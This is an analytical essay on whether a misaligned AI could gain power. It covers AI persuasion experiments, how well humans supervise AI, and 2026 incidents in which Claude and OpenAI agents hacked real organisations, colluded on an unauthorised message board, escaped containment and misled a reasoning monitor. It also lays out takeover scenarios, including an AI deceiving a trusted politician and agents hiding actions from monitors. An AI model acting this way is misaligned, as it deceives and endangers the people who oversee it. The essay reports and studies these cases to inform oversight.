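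Backing many people at once also gives the AI more ways to get caught. Suppose it backs 1,000 would-be dictators, each with a one in a thousand chance of success. At least one will probably succeed. But if each also has a 1 per cent chance of discovering who is helping them and telling the police, about ten will. The AI would have to hide its role from the people it backs, which gets harder the more it helps them.

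More worryingly, the essay suggests that an AI could gain wide reach by persuading very few people, if those people ran AI companies. The heads of these companies expect AI to turn out well, and like anyone else they are inclined to think highly of what they have made. An AI that won over one of them could put spyware into the code the company's models write for customers, and could reach almost a billion people through chat.

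A commenter asks what the AI would do with such power if it still needed humans to keep civilisation running. Another replies that it would convince everyone it was safe, speed up robot production, and take over once the robots could do the work. The AI would need less charm than Lenin had but much more patience, because people would have to believe its false safety claim for years.

One commenter also doubts that superhuman persuasion will come early. Skill at persuading others has probably helped people have children for a very long time, so evolution may have made us good at it, unlike advanced mathematics. If so, AI may have little room to surpass the best human persuaders. The commenter isn't sure, because AI already writes good legal arguments and persuasive comments on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. But people on that forum expect reasoned debate, whereas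 Charles Manson, as another commenter points out, used drugs and power games to control his followers.

### The adviser who is usually right

The dictators' followers at least knew that someone was trying to win them over. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues against picturing a persuasive AI as a salesman. In its example, a busy politician's AI is trying to turn them against a longtime adviser. The AI has been right many times before, including about an infrastructure bill, where the politician ignored its warning and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now it says that the adviser is secretly undermining the politician.

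Over the next month, the politician sees more evidence against the adviser. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work, a think tank publishes graphs showing that his advice was bad, and constituents send angry emails about an issue he said to ignore. The AI wrote or promoted much of this. When the politician asks it to defend the adviser, it offers the weakest arguments it can find.

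The AI in this essay outperforms people at every job they can do from a computer and makes AI research a hundred times faster. But its deception requires only a good track record. If an adviser has been right 199 times out of 200, it is sensible to believe the next thing they say, even if that is the time they decide to lie. The AI may not have to lie, since it can mention only the evidence that suits it.

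The essay says a second AI could help by exposing the first, but the politician might not know which one to believe, or might dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary mistake. A politician who stopped trusting AI altogether would work more slowly than rivals who still trusted it. The essay suggests that governments avoid giving all their copies of an AI a shared memory, so that it would be harder for the copies to keep their stories consistent.

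The politician could still easily check by talking to the adviser. The essay replies that people often keep false beliefs when others try to correct them, as tobacco executives did about smoking. But the executives made money from their belief, whereas the politician would lose a loyal ally by believing the lie. The AI would do better to tell a lie that the politician already wanted to believe or had no time to check.

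### Why people are hard to fool

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us think, especially when a false belief would harm them. He reasons from evolution that our ancestors would have stopped listening to others if listening had usually harmed them, so communication could last only because listeners were fairly good at rejecting harmful messages.

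Mercier calls our ability to evaluate what others tell us "open vigilance." We compare what we hear with what we already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and shares our interests. When these checks leave us unsure, we usually keep our old opinion. He therefore thinks we make more mistakes by being stubborn than by being gullible.

He supports this with the poor record of mass persuasion. Nazi propaganda made people more antisemitic mainly in places where antisemitism was already common, and election campaigns change few votes. He also points out that people can hold an alarming belief without doing much about it. In 2016 a rumour spread that powerful Democrats were abusing children in the basement of a pizzeria in Washington. One believer arrived with a rifle to free the children, and some left the restaurant a one-star review, but most did nothing.

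This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could win over a whole country with speeches. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the politician's AI could deceive him, because that AI passes Mercier's checks: it has been competent for years and has apparently wanted what the politician wants. Vigilance works on people partly because a human who pretended to be loyal for years would usually slip up, and we don't know whether an AI would. Mercier's argument is also about people in general, so it doesn't rule out an AI persuading the one engineer in 500.

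### Experiments on opinions

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure whether a short conversation changes someone's opinion about politics. A wrong opinion about rail fares does the person who holds it almost no harm, so Mercier would expect people to be less careful with such opinions than with their savings.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. On average, the models moved people about 9 points further than a control group. The researchers estimated that the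 most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people about 16 points, or 26 if they disagreed at the start. For one model, GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. The models that made the most factual claims also tended to get more of them wrong, and in the most persuasive set-ups about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. But telling a model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

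Giving the models personal information about participants added less than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear benefit from interaction, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message.

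Larger models were more persuasive, but only slightly. Ten times as much computing in training was associated with an increase of about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, a model trained with a thousand times as much would gain less than five points. The later stages of training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies from a small model at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o. People with little money could presumably use this method too.

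Newer models have been more persuasive than some of the usual human methods. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, chatbots raised support by about 20 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5 points. The comparison somewhat favors the chatbots, which typically wrote over 600 words and could answer objections, while the video lasted a minute at most. An earlier study in a similar setting had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Instructions to use facts don't make every model more persuasive, since they made GPT-4.1 considerably less so.

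Warning people that an AI is biased makes it less persuasive, but most of the effect remains. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT tried to correct a mistaken belief that each participant held about economic policy. Telling people that the model was biased against their party made the correction 28 per cent less effective.

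### AI against debaters and canvassers

None of those studies shows that AI is better than the most persuasive humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 87 of the best performers from a 1,154-entrant tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

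| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Before the second experiment, they spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Of the 275 people in the first two experiments, none was clearly better than the AI.

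The AI's advantage seems to come from how fast it writes. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

AI can now persuade people better than expert humans can in a written conversation, but apparently because it makes far more points than a human has time to type, not because it finds words no human would have thought of. The advantage might mostly disappear with a reader who sees only a short text, such as a minister who reads one-page memos. But nobody can limit how fast a hostile AI writes, and the experiments took place between October 2025 and May 2026, so they don't include the most capable models now available.

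The participants were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. This counts somewhat against Mercier's view, though the participants had little reason to check the claims.

The effects had mostly faded by September 2026, when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. This fading is a problem for a politician seeking votes next year, but it matters less if an AI only has to persuade someone to open a door that afternoon.

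### Petitions, donations and vaccines

An AI that needs human help has to get people to act, and people may not act even when they agree with it. In the fourth of those experiments, participants talked to either an AI or a canvasser, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI increased it by 21p. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

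In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested on 14,779 British adults whether a conversation with an AI makes people more likely to sign petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their real names and email addresses. The conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 points in the second.

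In the first study, how much the AI changed people's opinions was almost unrelated to how many signatures it got (a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions). In the second study, instructions to give information about the issue were among the best for changing opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

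This suggests that AI is better at getting sympathisers to act than at getting opponents to change sides. That fits the low-competence essay's prediction that a misaligned AI would work with people who already liked its goals, but it fits less well with a plan that requires the head of security to become a traitor.

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on a decision with personal consequences, whether to vaccinate a child against HPV, a virus that causes several cancers. The trial included 1,297 parents whose children, as far as they knew, had not had the vaccine. For at least three minutes, some read official health material and others talked to a chatbot that knew their main reason for not vaccinating. Both made parents more willing at first, but the chatbot did no better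 than the official material. After 45 days the chatbot's effect had gone, while the official material still had a modest one. Neither led more parents to report that their child had been vaccinated.

The trial, run in early 2025, gave GPT-4o only three minutes, so a 2026 model with an hour might do better. But the parents had no particular interest in resisting, and the AI was telling them something true and useful.

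### Getting people to listen

Nearly all of these experiments paid people to take part. A campaign has to find people who will talk to a chatbot about politics for nine minutes without pay. If a conversation moves opinion by 10 points but only one voter in 50 is willing to have it, the average shift across all voters is 0.2 points.

Sekhon, Wang and their co-authors (2025) considered both whether voters would receive a message and whether they would accept it. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the published version of the study estimates that persuasion by chatbot costs $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But campaigns can currently reach more people with traditional methods.

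Another study of a real election also found modest effects. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californian voters a chatbot with official information about the state's November 2024 referendums, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot's users answered detailed questions better, but it had no clear effect on whether or how they said they had voted. The chatbot wasn't designed to persuade them, so the study provides little evidence about what a manipulative version would do.

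Campaigns without AI show how hard it is to influence voters outside surveys. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds* reports that text messages raised turnout in the 2018 American midterm elections by a quarter of a percentage point. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes a campaign that targeted about half of 148,000 voters around Houston who probably doubted that elections were secure. The campaign used videos, texts, television advertisements and postcards to explain how officials protect the vote, but it did not increase these voters' trust in elections.

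An AI that people already use would have less trouble reaching them. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. The politician in the essay pays for the AI and reads its writing all day. A misaligned AI in that position would have many chances to persuade its targets, who would also have many chances to catch it.

### Attachment and delusion

Some people have become very attached to chatbots, and others have developed delusions while using them. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gives no figures but treats such cases as clear evidence that existing AIs can "hack" people, since some users damage their own lives for no benefit.

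In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares would be roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates come from OpenAI's own analysis of conversations, and such rare signs are hard to count accurately.

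We also can't tell from the estimates how many of these people would have been well without ChatGPT. Roughly one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, and many of them presumably use chatbots. A chatbot that agrees with everything could make a delusion worse without having caused it. To find out, researchers would have to follow similar people who use chatbots different amounts and compare how many become ill.

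Even if chatbots caused every case, an AI planning a takeover might not gain much from them. People in a mental health crisis make unreliable accomplices, and few of them can approve a change to a laboratory's security system. One commenter on the essay has the impression that people who fall in love with chatbots are rarely the engineers and security experts who would be most useful to an AI.

Attached users may be more useful to an AI than deluded ones, because they can be fully capable. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users who missed it complained so much that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026, so attachment delayed the removal by about six months but didn't prevent it. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o was trying to save itself, and a model that was trying might have got more help from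 the same customers.

### The maintainer who refused

AI agents have also tried to manipulate people outside persuasion experiments. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer (the person who decides which changes go into a program), but the maintainer refused.

People have used the same method successfully. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful work to XZ Utils, a tool in many Linux systems. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the existing maintainer was too slow and urged him to accept help, and he eventually gave Jia Tan control. Jia Tan then hid a backdoor in the tool. An engineer discovered it in 2024, partly because some logins were taking half a second too long.

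The maintainer's refusal in 2026 is encouraging, but it is one case, and an agent could write to a thousand maintainers as easily as to one. The XZ attack suggests that a patient agent might do better by being helpful for two years than by applying pressure. AIs would probably be good at this approach because they are good at producing useful code.

### The AI-box experiments

In 2002, Yudkowsky tried to show that locking up an AI wouldn't work if it could talk to its guard. He played an AI in a sealed computer, and a volunteer played a gatekeeper who could let it out. They talked by text for at least two hours. He couldn't offer the volunteer real money, and the volunteer could win by refusing to let him out. The first two volunteers had said that no AI could persuade them, but both let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

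Yudkowsky has never published the transcripts, so nobody else can tell what worked. He might have found an argument that would persuade a real gatekeeper, or one that works only on volunteers in a game, such as telling them that a surprising result would make people take AI risk more seriously. The volunteers also knew that they weren't releasing anything dangerous and could at worst lose a little money and look foolish, while a real gatekeeper who opened the box might be risking everyone's life.

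The guards lost three of the five games, which shows that confident people can be wrong about what they will do in a conversation. The games are weak evidence of how often a guard would give in, because only five people played the guard, all of them volunteers, and a human played the AI.

### Getting people to act against their own interests

The experiments show that AI can change people's opinions more than expert humans can, and that it can get people to sign a petition or give away part of a £1 bonus. But a takeover might need an official to hand over control of a weapons system, or an executive to ignore her own security staff. These people could lose their careers and freedom, and they have colleagues who will ask what they are doing.

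A conversation that gets someone to donate 21p won't necessarily get them to donate £2,100, let alone commit treason. We also can't assume that the effect grows with practice, because nobody has tested what happens after a year of daily conversation. An AI with money could also pay an official enough that they no longer saw helping it as against their interests.

None of the experiments tests an AI that acts as a trusted adviser either. Participants talked to a stranger for a few minutes, and the AI had no track record of being right. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that persuasion might work differently between people who already know and trust one another, and they call for research on repeated conversations and higher stakes.

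In a better experiment, researchers would hire people who already handle risky decisions, such as bank staff who approve payments or engineers who approve code. Participants would work in a simulated company for two months with an AI assistant that was nearly always right, and would earn a bonus of perhaps £2,000 for keeping to the company's rules. At an unpredictable point, the assistant would urge them to break a rule in a way that put the whole bonus at risk. They could check its claims, but this would take an hour. Other participants would get the same advice from a human colleague with an equally good record, or from an AI they had first used that morning.

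If people gave in to the familiar AI much more often than to the new one, that would be evidence for the trusted-adviser argument. If they gave in to the human colleague just as often as to the familiar AI, the problem would be trust in general, and companies could use their existing precautions against dishonest employees. The researchers could also require a second person's approval in half the cases to test whether the AI could persuade both people.

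The experiment would have to be large, because an AI that needs only one accomplice could succeed even if very few people would give in. If 100 people took part and all refused, the true rate could still easily be one in 50. Researchers would need about 1,500 refusals in a row to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one person in 500 would give in. Even then, an AI in a company with 1,000 engineers might persuade one of them to let it out, unless the company had made sure that no engineer could do so alone.

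## How well people supervise AI and respond to warnings

If no engineer can let an AI out alone, the AI has to get past the people who check its work, run the systems it works on and respond when something goes wrong. The low-competence essay expects these people to fail, while Kraus doubts that they would miss so much. People could also do one of these tasks well and another badly. For example, a bank might check every payment carefully but not know what to do when a thief gets in.

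### Looking right and being right

Developers train many AI models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a second program learns to predict those ratings, and the model learns to give answers that the second program rates highly. The model therefore learns to produce what people approve of, which isn't always correct. If raters check only part of each answer, the model learns to do well on that part.

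A model can win people's approval by being right, but on hard questions it also helps to make mistakes that are difficult to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to do this when nobody is trying to train a deceptive model. The study used two small models, one that chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another that wrote programs. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

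After RLHF, the evaluators approved the models' work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the work was hardly any more accurate.

| Task and source of the ratings | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, ratings from a public chatbot site | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
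| Programs, two simple tests standing in for ratings | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators in the first row did worse than random guessing between the two answers, which would be wrong half the time.

The first model learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to argue consistently. Before RLHF, it sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, and people noticed. The programming model learned to write wrong programs that were harder to read but still passed the simple tests people tend to try. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but failed nearly three-quarters of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF than on those it wrote before, so they weren't being lazy.

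Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward that was always correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flawed ratings probably caused the other models to mislead people. A technique for detecting deception from a model's internal activity had worked almost perfectly on a model with a deliberately planted flaw, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained on flawed ratings.

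Neither model was anywhere near human level, so an AI doesn't have to be cleverer than its supervisors for them to miss its mistakes. That supports the human-weakness reading, though the time limit matters a great deal. People working without a time limit had established the correct answers, so an evaluator who took longer could have found most of the errors in the question task. A company could allow an hour for each important answer, but it would then need a lot of evaluators.

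### Trusting a reliable machine

People can check work better with an AI's help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for reviewing default judgments, which courts make against people who don't respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers working alone did worse than the assistant on every legal requirement, but reviewers who used it did better than the assistant alone on most of them. They caught most of its mistakes. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided reviewers got right, but the assistant's good advice helped them more than its bad advice hurt.

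This is encouraging for courts, but average accuracy is a poor guide to how people would do against a misaligned AI, because the assistant wasn't choosing its mistakes. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors, they will miss about two of every ten that an AI makes by accident. But an AI that needs only one false approval can put its error where reviewers are least likely to look.

Expert reviewers may not agree on what counts as an error. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), people with PhD-level training judged whether 40 statistical analyses contained major mistakes, without knowing that AI agents had produced them. Three people reviewed each analysis. On average they passed 69 per cent, but their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nobody had planted known errors, so we can't tell which reviewers were right. But approval evidently depended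 a good deal on who did the reviewing, so a company in a hurry could keep trying new reviewers until one approved its work.

Better AI may also make people check less. Suppose it takes an hour to check a report, and a missed error wastes eight hours. If one report in four contains an error, each check saves two hours on average, which is more than the hour it takes. If one in fifty does, each check saves only about ten minutes, and a sensible reviewer will stop checking. The reviewer will also miss a report that an AI has falsified on purpose, which might do far more harm than wasting eight hours.

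*Counting the Bandages* (2026) found this effect in an AI reviewer, a Claude model that checked AI-written summaries of company accounts and could look up the original figures. The true error rate was 30 per cent, but the reviewer looked up about seven fewer figures per draft when the researchers told it the rate was 3 per cent. This matters because companies increasingly use AI to check AI, though the experiment doesn't show that people would do the same. A good track record therefore helps a misaligned AI by making its advice more persuasive and making checking that advice seem less worthwhile.

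### Claude's hacking tests

AI companies measure how well their models can hack by asking them to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six runs. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company whose test environment Anthropic was using.

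Human error explains most of this. Neither company had noticed the open connection, although the earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins either. Anthropic accepts that it could have checked the connections beforehand, watched the logs during the tests or told Claude which systems it was allowed to attack.

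Claude's ability also mattered, because the runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work and a much weaker model would probably have got stuck. And a misconfigured test doesn't explain why Claude carried on after seeing signs that its targets were real. Anthropic's first explanation, based on Claude's written reasoning, was that Claude thought the targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

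Anthropic later withdrew that judgement. The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's researchers reran parts of it with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model mostly attacked anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

Anthropic's experts had made much the same mistake as Wen and colleagues' evaluators. They were also in a hurry, because they wanted to disclose the incidents, and they accepted a plausible explanation from the AI. To their credit, they found the mistake and published it. But Anthropic also found that an AI monitor designed to catch reckless behaviour would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated. Anthropic's audits before release hadn't revealed misalignment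 this severe.

The first search also missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and they contained a fourth incident, which happened in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The people affected by the January incident heard about it more than six months after it happened.

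In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer Claude models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic isn't sure how far these results apply outside a simulation.

Meta has had the same problem as Anthropic and OpenAI. It has said that its models also hacked real systems during testing (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

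### The weeks before the Hugging Face attack

Anthropic could have prevented Claude's break-ins by making sure the tests had no internet connection. The escape at OpenAI was harder to prevent, because OpenAI had tested its sealed environment and its agents still got out through software flaws that nobody knew about.

The agents also cooperated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others took risks with their own tasks to get information for the group. The investigators think the agents together achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar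 ability probably couldn't have achieved alone.

However, OpenAI didn't need to know about the software flaws to stop the agents, because it had several warnings. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from Axios.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using a message board, and agents going online without permission. | The leaders who handle the July outage don't realise how significant this is. |
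| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity. | On-call staff let the evaluation continue. |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage. | The security team repairs the affected service, and the evaluations resume. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI agent. | OpenAI doesn't yet connect the attack with its own agents. |
| 19 July | A security alert flags unusual activity. | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation and makes the connection the next day. |

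Nearly eight weeks after the first warning, OpenAI decided to stop the evaluation. By then the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, though an attack is easier to catch once you know what it looked like. Staff also have to act on an alert, and those who received one in June decided not to stop the evaluation. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

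OpenAI had also made the agents more likely to misbehave. During training, models sometimes received rewards after getting around obstacles in ways they weren't supposed to, and such attempts became more common. The evaluation contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When OpenAI later tested models with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, their tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold in some cases.

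The attack needed both the agents' ability and OpenAI's mistakes. Less capable agents would probably have stayed in their sealed environment however carelessly OpenAI supervised them, and stopping the evaluation in June would probably have prevented the attack. The attack did not require superintelligence. The agents were formidable hackers, but the attack did not improve their scores, and OpenAI says that most of them already had the answer they needed and continued because they misunderstood how the test worked.

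Hugging Face did better than OpenAI. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face said it had caught and contained the attack before knowing who was responsible. It may also have been lucky, because by the morning of 12 July many of the agents' runs had ended and the rest weren't finding much they could use.

### Pauses

Both companies took expensive action once they understood what had happened. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also paused some training for two weeks (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began its review. OODA Loop reports that Anthropic then paused its riskier training for several weeks, and that some of it stayed paused after most training had resumed.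 Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

These pauses are evidence against the idea that AI companies will ignore every warning. OpenAI has also adopted one of the precautions Kraus would expect from competent people. It now requires AI monitoring of its strongest models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation, but it introduced the rule after the attack.

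Acting late can be enough if companies survive their failures and learn from them, as Barnett and colleagues expect. Events at OpenAI over the next two months suggest that this learning takes time. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI also disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that the training pause was the company's second in three months.

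OpenAI used the second pause to have its own agents attack its defences. The agents found more previously unknown flaws and again reached the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that any easy route to the internet would have left the agents visible to its monitors. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

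OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of competence than either pause, because the company acted before customers could be harmed. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### Pledges and competitors

Companies may still be unwilling to stop for long. In February 2026, as Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It did pause some of its training that summer, so it didn't ignore every danger after dropping the pledge. But that pause lasted only a few weeks, and its main rival was pausing too, so it probably did little to weaken Anthropic's competitive position.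 No leading company is yet known to have stopped for a year while its competitors carried on.

OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development of any system it can't sufficiently safeguard, but OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

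ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, since Anthropic could sincerely want everyone to slow down but not want to do it alone while its rivals continue. But good intentions won't slow development until the companies can agree to slow down and check that the others are doing so.

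### Outside investigators

Outside reviewers can find problems that a company misses or would rather not mention. Wijk and Cotra, who work for METR, and Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand transcripts. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and their review did not cover the company's own investigation or planned fixes. METR has said a full investigation could take weeks or months. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to establish what caused the misbehaviour and whether the company's remedies would work.

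Investigators need access, and companies don't always give much. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, they worked only from Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. For its study of the hacking incidents, METR will have at least eight weeks and access to Anthropic's employees.

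METR also spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publishing it might show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check METR's conclusions.

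METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold the company set for itself. Cotra went further in a comment that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. Their disagreement with Anthropic shows the weakness of letting a company decide whether its models have crossed its own warning threshold.

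Outsiders can also find problems without being able to confirm that anyone has fixed them. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

### Incidents nobody reports

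We know about these incidents because companies looked for them and published what they found. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and a company that never searches its transcripts will have no incidents to report. A low count may therefore mean that a company is careful or that it isn't looking. Successful supervision, such as a monitor stopping an agent in the first minute, also seldom gets reported. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, rightly cautioned in the summer that two disclosures don't establish an industry-wide pattern.

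The companies had also switched off many of the safeguards they use for customers, because they wanted to measure what the models could do. The incidents therefore make supervision of ordinary products look worse than it probably is.

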